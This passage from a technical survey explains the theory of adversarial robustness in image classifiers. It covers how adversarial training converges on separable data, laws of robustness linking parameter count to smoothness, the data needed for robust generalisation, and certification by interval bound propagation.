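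On such data, clean gradient descent on the logistic loss eventually approaches the classifier with this margin, which is as robust to ℓ2 changes as possible. It does so slowly because, once every example is on the correct side, the gradient shrinks exponentially as the scores grow, so the weights grow only like $\log t$ after $t$ steps.

Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, illustrate this with a single training example, $x = (1, 0)$ with label $+1$, and weights that start at $(0, c)$. Let $c = 10$. Clean training raises only the first weight and never corrects the second. The margin reaches 0.9 once the first weight is about 20.6, which takes roughly 930 million steps of size 1. With adversarial training at ε = 0.9, the attack moves the example against the current weights, so each update also shrinks the misplaced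 second weight. The same margin then takes 13 steps. (Theorem 6 in the paper states a far larger number for clean training, which this calculation doesn't support, but the number of steps does grow exponentially with $c$.)

Their simplest proof concerns an adversarial version of the perceptron, an old algorithm that updates the weights only when it meets an example it gets wrong. Here it also updates when an attack of size ε < γ would succeed:

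$$w \leftarrow w + y\,x - \varepsilon\,\frac{w}{\|w\|_2}.$$

Let $w^*$ be the weights of length 1 with the largest margin, and let no example be longer than 1. Every update moves $w$ at least $\gamma-\varepsilon$ in the direction of $w^*$, but raises its squared length by at most $(1+\varepsilon)^2$. After $T$ updates $w$ has therefore moved at least $T(\gamma-\varepsilon)$ towards $w^*$, while its length is at most $\sqrt T(1+\varepsilon)$. Both can be true only if

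$$T \le \Big(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{\gamma-\varepsilon}\Big)^2.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, training reaches a margin of 0.5 within 9 updates and a margin of 0.9 within 361. For logistic regression, Charles and colleagues prove that adversarial gradient descent needs a number of steps polynomial in $1/(\gamma-\varepsilon)$.

Fitting attacked examples is not enough by itself to reach a large margin quickly. Charles and colleagues also consider a learner that keeps every attacked example it has seen and, in each round, picks any linear classifier that fits them all. Even with two training points, this learner's margin can stay small for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the dimension. A classifier can be fragile in exponentially many directions, and each attack rules out only a few of them. Gradient steps avoid having to rule out these directions one by one because they move the weights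 towards a large margin.

### When the attack changes the destination

*Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) measures how quickly the direction of the weights approaches that of the largest-margin classifier. With ℓ2 attacks, the error in direction after $T$ steps falls roughly as $1/\sqrt T$, compared with $1/\log T$ for clean training. Ignoring factors that depend on the data, reducing this error to 0.05 takes about 400 steps with adversarial training and about 485 million with clean training.

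This speed-up requires an attack limit $\varepsilon$ just below $\gamma$, and the gap between them must shrink as the number of steps grows. In practice nobody knows $\gamma$ in advance. At a fixed limit below $\gamma$, the weights still grow logarithmically, but about $\gamma/(\gamma-\varepsilon)$ times faster, which is 10 times for $\gamma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.9$. If the limit exceeds $\gamma$, no classifier withstands the attack on every example, and training amounts to clean training with a penalty on the size of the weights.

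For ℓ2 attacks below the margin, clean and adversarial training approach the same classifier at different speeds. Under other norms, they approach different classifiers. For example, training against ℓ∞ changes leads to the classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin after the worst allowed ℓ∞ change to each example. For these norms, Li and colleagues prove only the slow logarithmic rate. The difference in classifiers fits the feature explanation better than the faster convergence under ℓ2 attacks does, because a linear classifier that points in a new direction weights its inputs differently.

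They also trained networks with one hidden layer, which the theorems don't cover, to tell handwritten 2s from 9s. Adversarial training reduced the loss on clean training pictures faster than clean training did, and the advantage shrank in wider networks.

### Clean training in a two-neuron network

Slow convergence isn't confined to linear models. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, a paper from March 2026, analyses clean gradient descent in the network

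$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x+b_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x+b_2),$$

with two training points, $x = -1$ labelled $-1$ and $x = 1$ labelled $+1$. The most robust boundary is at zero, with a margin of 1. For almost every starting point from which the network already has a low enough loss, the margin falls short of 1 by an amount of order $1/\ln t$, and no faster (Theorem 5.1).

Each neuron comes to respond to only one of the two points, and the boundary then lies at

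$$x^\star = \frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}.$$

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows only like $\ln t$. In simulations with a standard random start, the constant was 1 or more in over 10% of successful runs. In those runs, getting within 0.01 of the best margin requires a denominator of about 100, which takes more than $10^{40}$ steps.

Getting within 0.1 requires a denominator of only about 10, which takes some hundreds of thousands of steps at the step size in the simulations. Clean training therefore reaches most of the available margin in this network, whereas PGD reduces clean-trained image networks to almost zero accuracy. The theorem shows that longer clean training is an inefficient way to gain the last part of the margin, but it doesn't explain why image networks are fragile. It also doesn't show that adversarial training would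 be faster here, since the paper analyses only clean training. The paper cites other settings in which clean training, however long it runs, converges to solutions that are less robust than they could be.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Convergence proofs give widths that are sufficient but usually far larger than necessary. Lower bounds show how much capacity is necessary. Gao and colleagues measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which a class of classifiers can assign every possible combination of labels. A class that can fit any labels on any $n$ well-separated inputs may have a VC dimension of only about $n\log n$. If it must also give the right label throughout a ball around each input, its VC dimension must be at least of order $nd$ (Theorem 6.1).

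Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, extend this to a trade-off between size and smoothness. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in a function's output to change in its input. Suppose a function $f$ with $p$ parameters fits $n$ noisy labels in $d$ dimensions, with a squared training error at least $\kappa$ below the noise level $\sigma^2$. Then, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

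$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\kappa}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. The square root in the bound is 55 for a network with one parameter per training image, 3.7 for a ResNet-18 with about 11 million parameters, and 1 for a network with 154 million. The bound holds for every function in the class, so no training method can avoid it. Distilling a large network into a small one helps by at most a logarithmic factor.

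The proof asks how likely one fixed function is to fit random labels of $+1$ and $-1$. It assumes isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function of a high-dimensional input rarely strays far from its average. For a function with Lipschitz constant $L$,

$$\Pr\big[|f(x)-\mathbb E f|\ge t\big] \le 2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}.$$

To fit the labels perfectly, a function must differ from its average by at least 1 on all the inputs with one of the two labels. About half of the $n$ inputs have that label, so the chance that a given function fits perfectly is roughly $e^{-nd/L^2}$, ignoring constants. If the class contains $N$ functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most $N$ times as large. A network with $p$ parameters of limited size behaves like a class with $\log N \approx p$, so a fit is plausible only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

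The bound is nearly the best possible. For inputs at least 1 apart, let $g$ fall smoothly from 1 at distance zero to 0 at distance 1. The function

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n g\big(\|x-x_i\|\big)\,y_i$$

then fits every label with a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with $n$ or $d$. Its $n(d+1)$ parameters are simply the coordinates and labels of the training points. So $nd$ is roughly the cost of storing the whole training set and covering the space around each point.

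### What the law assumes

The law depends on label noise, because without it a small smooth function may be enough to fit the data. On the parallel plates of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, for example, a linear boundary with $d+1$ parameters is robust however many training points there are. The law therefore requires extra parameters for a smooth fit to labels that no simple rule predicts. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level could avoid this requirement, and they cite the early-stopping experiments of Rice and colleagues as support.

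It is unclear which value of $d$ to use, because natural images probably vary along far fewer directions than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with this smaller effective dimension in place of $d$, and they prove it for data on certain curved surfaces. For MNIST they consider effective dimensions between 15 and 150, which give roughly one to ten million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million.

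They call the comparison highly speculative, and for ImageNet the result depends heavily on the effective dimension chosen. Assuming it is about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values, they predict that a robust network needs $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters, more than the $10^8$ to $10^9$ of robust networks at the time. But they cite another estimate of the effective dimension, about 40. With 14 million pictures, that gives only 560 million parameters, which those networks already had. On CIFAR-10, an effective dimension of 40 would reduce the predicted number of parameters from 154 million to 2 million.

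Two further gaps separate the law from adversarial training. The law concerns ℓ2 changes and the fit to training labels, whereas most experiments measure accuracy on test images under ℓ∞ attack. The Lipschitz constant also depends on the steepest point anywhere in the input space, so a network could have a large constant because it is steep far from natural images and still classify natural images robustly.

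### Extensions from 2026

Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, remove the dependence on the steepest place. They point out that multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 100 multiplies the Lipschitz constant by 100 without changing a single prediction. They replace it with the average distance $S(f)$ from an input to the nearest input with a different predicted label. If a classifier's training error is at least $\kappa$ below the lowest true error in its class, then in high dimensions

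$$S(f) \lesssim \frac1\kappa\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}}.$$

With $n$ training examples, input dimension $d$ and about $n$ parameters, typical inputs lie within a distance of order $1/\sqrt d$ of the decision boundary. Keeping them a fixed distance away again takes about $nd$ parameters. This version applies to finite classes of classifiers, where $p$ is the logarithm of the number of classifiers, and it still assumes isoperimetry. For infinite classes, von Berg and colleagues prove a similar law using a measure based on the classifier's scores. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had a larger average distance to the boundary and higher test accuracy.

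Another extension removes the limit on the size of the weights. Bubeck and Sellke had shown that three-layer networks with unbounded weights can break the law, but the two-layer case remained open. Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, a preprint from July, proves it for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activation functions. If a network with $m$ hidden neurons fits $n$ random labels of $\pm1$, then with high probability

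$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge c\sqrt{\frac{n}{m\log(Cmnd)}}.$$

A two-layer network has about $md$ parameters, so this matches $\sqrt{nd/p}$ except for the logarithm. A smooth fit needs roughly one neuron per training example.

The proof works because the function's Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how sharply it can bend, however large the network's weights are. Each ReLU neuron bends the function along one flat surface in the input space, and bends along different surfaces can't cancel each other. After neurons that share a surface are merged, each remaining neuron can therefore change the slope by at most $2L$. Shmalo proves a version of the bound that counts only distinct bends, so redundant neurons don't weaken it. The theorem assumes inputs from a sphere or a Gaussian distribution, and the question is still largely open for smooth activation functions.

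The isoperimetry assumption is harder to remove. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) does not use it, and More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, summarise its result as a lower bound of order $n^{1/d}$ on the Lipschitz constant for arbitrary data distributions. For CIFAR-10, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004, so the bound is almost trivial at that dimension. With an effective dimension of 10, it would be about 3.

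All these bounds concern how well a network fits the training set, and a large enough network can satisfy them by smoothly memorising the noise in its labels. More and colleagues prove that if the attack limit is small enough, such a network must still have a higher loss on attacked test inputs than on attacked training inputs, because it can't predict the noise in new labels.

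## How much data does robustness on new inputs need?

To say anything about new inputs, a proof must limit how much worse a network does on them than on its training examples. Let $\hat R(f)$ be the share of training examples that some allowed perturbation makes the network $f$ misclassify, and $R(f)$ the same share for new inputs. The robust generalisation gap is

$$\text{Gap}(f) = R(f) - \hat R(f).$$

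If a network correctly classifies every training example under every allowed perturbation, and a theorem limits the gap between its robust accuracy on the training set and on new inputs to 10 percentage points, then its robust accuracy on new inputs is at least 90%.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a wide network on CIFAR-10. Under PGD attack, it classified essentially all training pictures correctly but only 47% of test pictures, a gap of some 50 points. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of test pictures correctly, and the gap was 13 points. They suggest that 50,000 training pictures may be enough to learn accurate classification but not robust classification.

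### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

They prove that such a difference can exist in a simple model. Each input has $d$ values and consists of a class mean plus noise:

$$x = y\mu + \text{noise}, \qquad \|\mu\|_2 = \sqrt d,$$

where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and the noise in each value is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The learner averages its $n$ examples, after flipping the sign of those labelled $-1$, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier:

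$$w = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i.$$

With $d = 10{,}000$, σ = 5 and every entry of μ equal to 1, each weight is 1 plus noise with standard deviation $5/\sqrt n$. On a new input, the score for the correct class averages about 10,000 for any $n$, and an ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.5 can lower it by $0.5\,\|w\|_1$. These formulas give the values in the table.

| Examples averaged | Average score | Standard deviation of score | Reduction by attack | Clean error | Robust error |
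|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,550 | 20,300 | 0.004% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 1,220 | 9,800 | almost 0% | 43% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 940 | 7,500 | almost 0% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 560 | 5,000 | almost 0% | almost 0% |

A single example gives very noisy weights, but on clean inputs the errors in 10,000 weights mostly cancel. They don't cancel under attack, because the attack lowers the correct class's score by an amount that grows with the size of every weight, including the part that is noise. Averaging more examples shrinks the noise and removes the advantage it gives the attacker.

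The noise contributes about $0.8\,d\sigma/\sqrt n$ to $\|w\|_1$, so the attack outweighs the average score of $d$ until $n$ reaches roughly $0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$. One example is enough for high clean accuracy if σ is at most a small multiple of $d^{1/4}$. When σ grows in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, the number of examples needed for robustness grows in proportion to $\sigma^2$, and therefore to $\sqrt d$. With $d = 10^8$ and σ = 50, one example still gives almost perfect clean accuracy, but it takes about 480 examples to bring robust error below 50%, compared with 5 in the smaller problem.

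Schmidt and colleagues prove that $64\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy with high probability, if $\sigma \le d^{1/4}/32$ and ε is between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$. A cleverer algorithm couldn't do much better. If σ is a constant times $d^{1/4}$, any learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost 50% (Theorem 6) when

$$n \le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}.$$

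The proof treats μ as unknown, with each entry drawn from a standard normal distribution. After $n$ examples, the best estimate of μ is their average $w$ shrunk towards zero:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}\,w.$$

Conditional on the training data, new inputs from the two classes have distributions of the same shape, centred on $\hat\mu$ and $-\hat\mu$. When $n$ is small, every entry of $\hat\mu$ is smaller than ε in magnitude. The attacker can then subtract $\hat\mu$ from inputs of the first class and add it to inputs of the second. This centres both distributions on zero, so no classifier trained on those examples can tell the classes apart. With $d = 10^8$, σ = 50 and ε = 0.5, the exact form of the theorem gives an expected robust error of at least 44% for every algorithm trained on 17 examples. The same two perturbations work against every algorithm, which is another way for attacks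 to transfer between networks.

The fragility in this example comes from noise in the weights. The attack lowers the mean of each input value only from 1 to 0.5, so no single value is fragile. A classifier with accurate weights is both accurate and robust here, unlike in the model of Tsipras and colleagues.

### When a threshold replaces the extra data

Whether robustness needs more data depends on the kind of input. In a second model, each value is $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with the class pattern slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for high clean accuracy. The number of examples a linear classifier needs to become robust grows roughly as $\sqrt d$. But rounding every value to $+1$ or $-1$ undoes any ℓ∞ change smaller than 1, so a classifier that rounds first is robust after one example (Theorem 10).

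MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so they resemble this second model. When Schmidt and colleagues built fixed thresholds into the first layer of an MNIST network, it needed far fewer examples to become robust. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

They also trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Reaching a given accuracy under attack took many more training images than reaching the same clean accuracy. SVHN has more than 600,000 training images, enough for both accuracies to level off, and clean accuracy did so with far fewer images. These results agree with the Gaussian model that robustness needs more data, but they don't test the predicted growth with $\sqrt d$.

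### Pictures without labels

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, show that most of the extra examples need no labels. Their method, self-training, has two stages:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples and use it to guess labels for the unlabelled ones.
2. Train the final classifier on the examples with guessed labels.

In the Gaussian model, wrong guesses weaken the average without changing its direction. If a third of the guesses are wrong, the signal in the average is $\tfrac23-\tfrac13 = \tfrac13$ as strong, and it takes about nine times as many examples to make up for it. Theorem 2 guarantees at most 0.1% robust error with only as many labels as clean accuracy requires. The proof requires 72 times as many unlabelled inputs as a fully labelled learner would need, but this factor doesn't grow with the dimension. If only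 a share α of the unlabelled inputs belongs to the task, the learner needs $1/\alpha$ times as many relevant inputs.

One experiment on CIFAR-10 added 500,000 unlabelled pictures selected from a larger collection, labelled them with the predictions of a network trained on clean pictures, and then used TRADES, an adversarial training method. Accuracy under the strongest attack tried was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without the extra pictures, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. On SVHN at a limit of 4/255, adding 531,000 unlabelled pictures raised accuracy under PGD from 75.3% to 86.0%. Using the true labels for the added pictures gave 86.4%, so nearly all the benefit came from the pictures themselves.

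Noisy weights in the Gaussian model may explain why adversarial training needs more data, but they don't explain why image networks need adversarial training at all. In the model, enough data makes a simple average robust without any attacks during training. But when Carmon and colleagues trained a network on the same enlarged CIFAR-10 set without attacks, it had 96.4% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack.

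### Bounding the gap by complexity

The Gaussian results apply to one distribution. Learning theory also offers bounds that hold for any distribution, and the most common kind measures how well a class of functions can fit pure noise. Give each training example a random sign $\xi_i = \pm1$ and find the function in the class whose losses match the signs best. The average match is the Rademacher complexity:

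$$\mathcal R_n = \mathbb E\Big[\sup_{f}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i\,\ell(f, x_i, y_i)\Big].$$

Let the loss be 1 if some allowed perturbation causes an error and 0 otherwise. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in the class then satisfies

$$R(f) \le \hat R(f) + 2\mathcal R_n + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 50,000 pictures and δ = 0.01 the last term is only 0.007, so nearly everything depends on the complexity.

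Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, prove that for linear classifiers an ℓ∞ attack never lowers the Rademacher complexity, and that it adds an unavoidable dependence on the dimension $d$ unless the weights have a bounded ℓ1 norm. This dependence comes from the term $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ in the worst-case margin, which adds at most $\varepsilon\max\|w\|_1/\sqrt n$ to the complexity of the margins on $n$ training examples. If the class limits the ℓ2 norm of the weights to $W$, then $\|w\|_1$ can be as large as $W\sqrt d$, so this bound becomes $\varepsilon W\sqrt{d/n}$. Limiting the ℓ1 norm to $W$ instead removes the factor $\sqrt d$. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) extends the analysis to attacks in any ℓp norm and determines exactly when a dimension term appears.

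For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt d$ is 55, so at ε = 8/255 the extra term is at most $1.7\,W/\sqrt n$. If a picture's values average 0.5, its length is at least 28, and the clean complexity is at least about $20\,W/\sqrt n$. The attack thus adds less than a tenth to the complexity, far too little to explain a gap several times as large under attack as without one.

The comparison is even milder for the class of all bounded functions with a given Lipschitz constant, which More and colleagues study using squared error as the loss. The worst error near $x$ comes from either the highest or the lowest value of the function in that neighbourhood. As functions of $x$, these two values have the same Lipschitz constant as the original function, so an attack at most doubles the complexity of the loss. But in high dimensions the class's complexity shrinks only about as fast as $n^{-1/d}$, so offsetting a doubling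 takes about $2^d$ times as much data.

The bound is uninformative for deep networks with no limit on their weights. Adversarial training can fit completely random labels, so a large network can match nearly any pattern of errors on the training set. The complexity is then close to one half, so the bound guarantees only that robust error is at most 1.

### A margin bound for deep networks

Bounds that depend on the trained weights might do better. *S2O*, published in March 2026, restates one by Xiao and colleagues for ReLU networks without biases and ℓ2 attacks. For a network with $H$ layers of width $m$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

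$$R(f) \le \hat R_\gamma(f) + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2H^2m\ln(Hm)\,\Phi(f)+\ln(Hn/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}\right),$$

$$\Phi(f) = \prod_{l=1}^H\|W_l\|_2^2\ \sum_{l=1}^H\frac{\|W_l\|_F^2}{\|W_l\|_2^2}.$$

- $\hat R_\gamma(f)$ is the share of training examples for which the worst perturbation leaves the correct class less than γ ahead of the runner-up. A larger γ raises this share but shrinks the second term.
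- $B$ is the greatest length an input can have, and $B+\varepsilon$ the greatest length after an attack.
- $\|W_l\|_2$ is the most that layer $l$ can stretch a vector. The product over all layers limits the network's Lipschitz constant.
- $\|W_l\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared weights in layer $l$. Divided by $\|W_l\|_2^2$, it roughly counts the directions the layer uses, and is never less than 1.
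- $H^2m\ln(Hm)$ is the price for the network's size, and $n$ is the number of training examples.

An older bound by Farnia and colleagues multiplied Φ by $(1+C)^2$, where $C$ contains products of the layers' norms. In a network of ten layers that each stretch vectors by a factor of at most 2, $C$ is about two million times ε divided by a lower limit on the size of the loss gradient. Xiao and colleagues removed this factor of $(1+C)^2$.

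In the newer bound, ε appears only in the term $B+\varepsilon$. A CIFAR-10 picture can have a Euclidean length of up to 55, and an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 has a length of at most 1.7, so the attack raises this term by about 3%. Any larger difference between the clean and robust generalization gaps has to come from smaller margins or larger weights, which the bound allows for but doesn't predict.

Its numerical value is no use for ordinary networks either. The scores can't be longer than $B$ times the product of the stretching factors, so γ can't usefully exceed $\sqrt2$ times that length. Substituting this largest margin, and the smallest possible sum in Φ, shows that the second term is always at least about

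$$\sqrt{\frac{H^3m\ln(Hm)}{2n}},$$

ignoring the constant hidden in the $O$. For ten layers of width 500 and 50,000 examples this is 6.5, whatever the weights, while an error rate can't exceed 1. It would take more than two million examples just to bring this minimum down to 1. Such bounds can still suggest what to penalise in training, which is how *S2O* uses its own version.

### Stability and predictors outside the class

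Stability arguments concern the training algorithm instead of the hypothesis class. An algorithm is stable if replacing one training example and running it again changes the loss on any single input only slightly, so an algorithm that memorises its examples is not stable. If the change is at most β, the expected gap between training and test loss is also at most β, because a training example differs from a new one only in having been used in training.

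Adversarial training is harder to keep stable because a small change in the weights can make its updates jump. For a smooth convex loss and small enough steps, an update on a shared example never moves two runs further apart, but an adversarial update can. Suppose two runs on a linear classifier differ in one weight, which is 0.001 in the first and −0.001 in the second. The ℓ∞ attack moves the corresponding input value in opposite directions in the two runs. With ε = 8/255 and a step size of 0.1, a perceptron update on the same example pushes the weights past each other and increases their distance from 0.002 to 0.0043. Such differences can build up over a long adversarial training run, which fits the timing of robust overfitting. Several recent papers listed by More and colleagues explain robust generalisation in this way. For a network that memorises, though, a worst-case β is too large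 to be informative.

In ordinary learning, if a class of classifiers has finite VC dimension, a member with low training error also does well on new inputs, given enough data. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved that a finite VC dimension is also enough for robust learning, but only if the learner may return a predictor from outside the class, such as a majority vote of several members, which need not itself be a member. For some classes, no method that must pick a member succeeds, however much data it has. Adversarial training picks a single network from a fixed class, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it generalises. Carmon and colleagues describe the result as a barrier that can exist in addition to the need for more samples.

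### Generated pictures and larger networks

Since about 2023, researchers have taken most of their extra training pictures from diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, call this approach arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far. Their CIFAR-10 experiments use 1, 20 or 50 million generated pictures, up to 1,000 for each real one.

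The generator in this recipe trains on no extra real pictures, so its output can't contain new facts about the classes. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues covers any procedure that starts from $n$ examples, including one that trains a generator first. The improvement therefore suggests that earlier methods didn't achieve all the robustness that 50,000 pictures allow. The generator may help because its design builds in assumptions about what pictures look like, which Schmidt and colleagues mention as one way around the bound.

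If generated pictures helped only by covering the data manifold more densely, they should help little, because on a 20-dimensional manifold, 1,000 times as many points reduce the spacing between them by a factor of only 1.4. Huang and colleagues found that training on generated pictures makes the network's internal features easier to separate and makes them vary along fewer directions. They also trained classifiers to match a diffusion model's internal activations. This raised both clean and robust accuracy further and again made features easier to separate, but it didn't reduce the number of directions in the same way. These measurements favour the feature explanation, although they don't show that the change in features caused the gain.

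The best results are well above those of 2019. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench, a public ranking that uses AutoAttack, though the newest of these networks are from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 had 75.28% accuracy under attack and 93.6% on clean pictures. The 98 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255 averaged 53.44% under attack. For CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many pictures per class, the average was 32.12%. Having less data per class may explain part of the difference, but telling 100 classes apart is also harder.

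Clean accuracy is still lower than with ordinary training. The record holder is 5.9 points below the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, and the 98 networks average 7.6 points below clean-trained networks of the same or a similar architecture. Bunzel had to use a similar architecture for more than half of them, but the difference is almost the same, 7.9 points, when only exact matches are counted.

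If the gap shrank as $1/\sqrt n$, as the margin bound suggests for fixed weights and margins, 1,000 times as much data would divide it by about 32. Error under attack has fallen much less, from 37.5% for Carmon and colleagues' network to 24.7% for the record holder, and the two networks differ in architecture and method as well as data. The formula doesn't strictly apply to generated pictures, because they aren't independent samples of the real distribution.

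*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarises an earlier study that varied the size of CIFAR-10 networks and the amount of generated data. Robust accuracy rose with both. Better generated pictures made training more efficient, while poor ones limited the benefit of scale. The study estimates that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, which must be an extrapolation, since the best network on RobustBench is 15 points lower. Part of the remaining error comes from attacked pictures that also fool people, because the perturbation has changed what the picture appears to show. A network that gives such a picture a label other than the original isn't clearly wrong.

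## Can the robustness of a trained network be certified?

A certificate is a proof about one finished network and one input, and it holds however the network was trained. Accuracy under AutoAttack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The theorems of Li and Li and of Allen-Zhu and Li show that a training method probably produces a robust network if the data have a certain simple form, which photographs may not have, so they don't give a lower bound for any particular network trained on photographs.

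To certify a picture $x$ with label $y$, a program called a verifier examines how far the score of the correct class leads the others in the worst case:

$$\min_{\delta\in S}\ \min_{i\ne y}\ \big[f_y(x+\delta)-f_i(x+\delta)\big].$$

If this minimum is positive, the picture is safe. A complete verifier finds its sign exactly, but the problem is NP-complete, and the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. An incomplete verifier quickly computes a number that can't exceed the minimum. A positive result proves that the picture is safe, while a negative one leaves the question open. On any test set, therefore,

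$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{robust accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

### A gap of 42 points

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports upper and lower bounds on the robust accuracy of a seven-layer network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The network had 41.62% accuracy under AutoAttack. A complete verifier, given up to ten minutes per image, certified none of the first 500 test images. The network's robust accuracy could therefore be almost anything between 0% and 42%.

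The true value may well be close to 42%, since repeated attacks on such networks tend to find similar losses. But the covering explanation assumes that if a strong attack fails, no other allowed perturbation succeeds, and the verifier couldn't prove this for any of the 500 pictures.

De Palma also trained networks of the same design to be certifiable. They averaged 36.40% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.05% certified accuracy, so their average robust accuracy is known to within 1.4 points. But their clean accuracy was 55.18%, compared with 78.16% for the attack-trained network.

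### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest incomplete verifier is interval bound propagation (IBP), which Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) describe in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. It starts with the interval of values that each input can take and computes an interval for every neuron, layer by layer. If the inputs to a layer have centres $c$ and half-widths $r$, its outputs have

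$$\text{centres } Wc+b \quad\text{and}\quad \text{half-widths } |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then replaces any negative endpoint with zero.

Suppose a network has two inputs, $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. The hidden neurons compute $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, and the correct class leads by $h_1-h_2-0.7$. On the clean input the lead is $1.1-0.1-0.7 = 0.3$. IBP proceeds as follows:

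1. The inputs lie in [0.5, 0.7] and [0.4, 0.6].
2. Their sum has centre 1.1 and half-width 0.2, so it lies in [0.9, 1.3]. Their difference has centre 0.1 and the same half-width, so it lies in [−0.1, 0.3].
3. The ReLU leaves the first interval unchanged and cuts the second to [0, 0.3].
4. The lead is at least $0.9-0.3-0.7 = -0.1$.

IBP can't certify this input, although the network is robust there, because the bound combines the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$. No input gives both, since the first requires $x_1 = 0.5$ and the second requires $x_1 = 0.7$.

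A complete verifier can resolve this by splitting the problem into two cases. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the second neuron is on and the lead simplifies to $2x_2-0.7$, which is at least 0.1. If $x_1 < x_2$, the neuron is off and the lead is $x_1+x_2-0.7$, which is at least 0.2. The lead is positive in both cases, so the input is safe. Each additional neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons can produce about a billion.

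Interval bound propagation (IBP) is exact for a linear classifier, because the half-width it computes for the score, $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, equals the worst-case shift. Its intervals become too wide in later layers, where it treats neurons that depend on the same pixels as if they could vary independently. If a neuron has 100 inputs with intervals of equal width and weights of 0.1 or −0.1, its interval is ten times as wide as theirs, even if the actual changes mostly cancel. Three such layers can widen the intervals a thousandfold.

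Adversarial training penalises only the outputs that attacks produce. A network can keep those outputs correct by letting the effects of different neurons cancel, as in the example, and the training objective doesn't penalise this. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites earlier work showing that training with IBP tightens the bounds, while other kinds of training don't.

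### Training on the bound

Certified training minimises the loss at the bound, whereas adversarial training minimises the loss under attack. With the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ for a lead of $m$, the example above has a loss of 0.64 under the worst attack and 0.74 at the IBP bound. To lower the loss at the bound, training has to narrow the intervals, for example by shrinking weights, and this leaves the network less freedom to fit the data.

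Training with tighter bounds has given worse results than training with IBP's looser bounds. Melis and colleagues report one proposed reason, that tighter bounds make the loss less continuous and harder to minimise. IBP also has difficulties early in training, and the first IBP method had to raise ε gradually over hundreds of passes through the data to keep training stable.

Most of the best recent methods combine attacks with bounds. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

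$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{bound}}.$$

Another method, SABR, computes intervals only for a small box around an adversarially perturbed image. Neither method's loss is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The certificates are still valid because a verifier checks the trained network separately.

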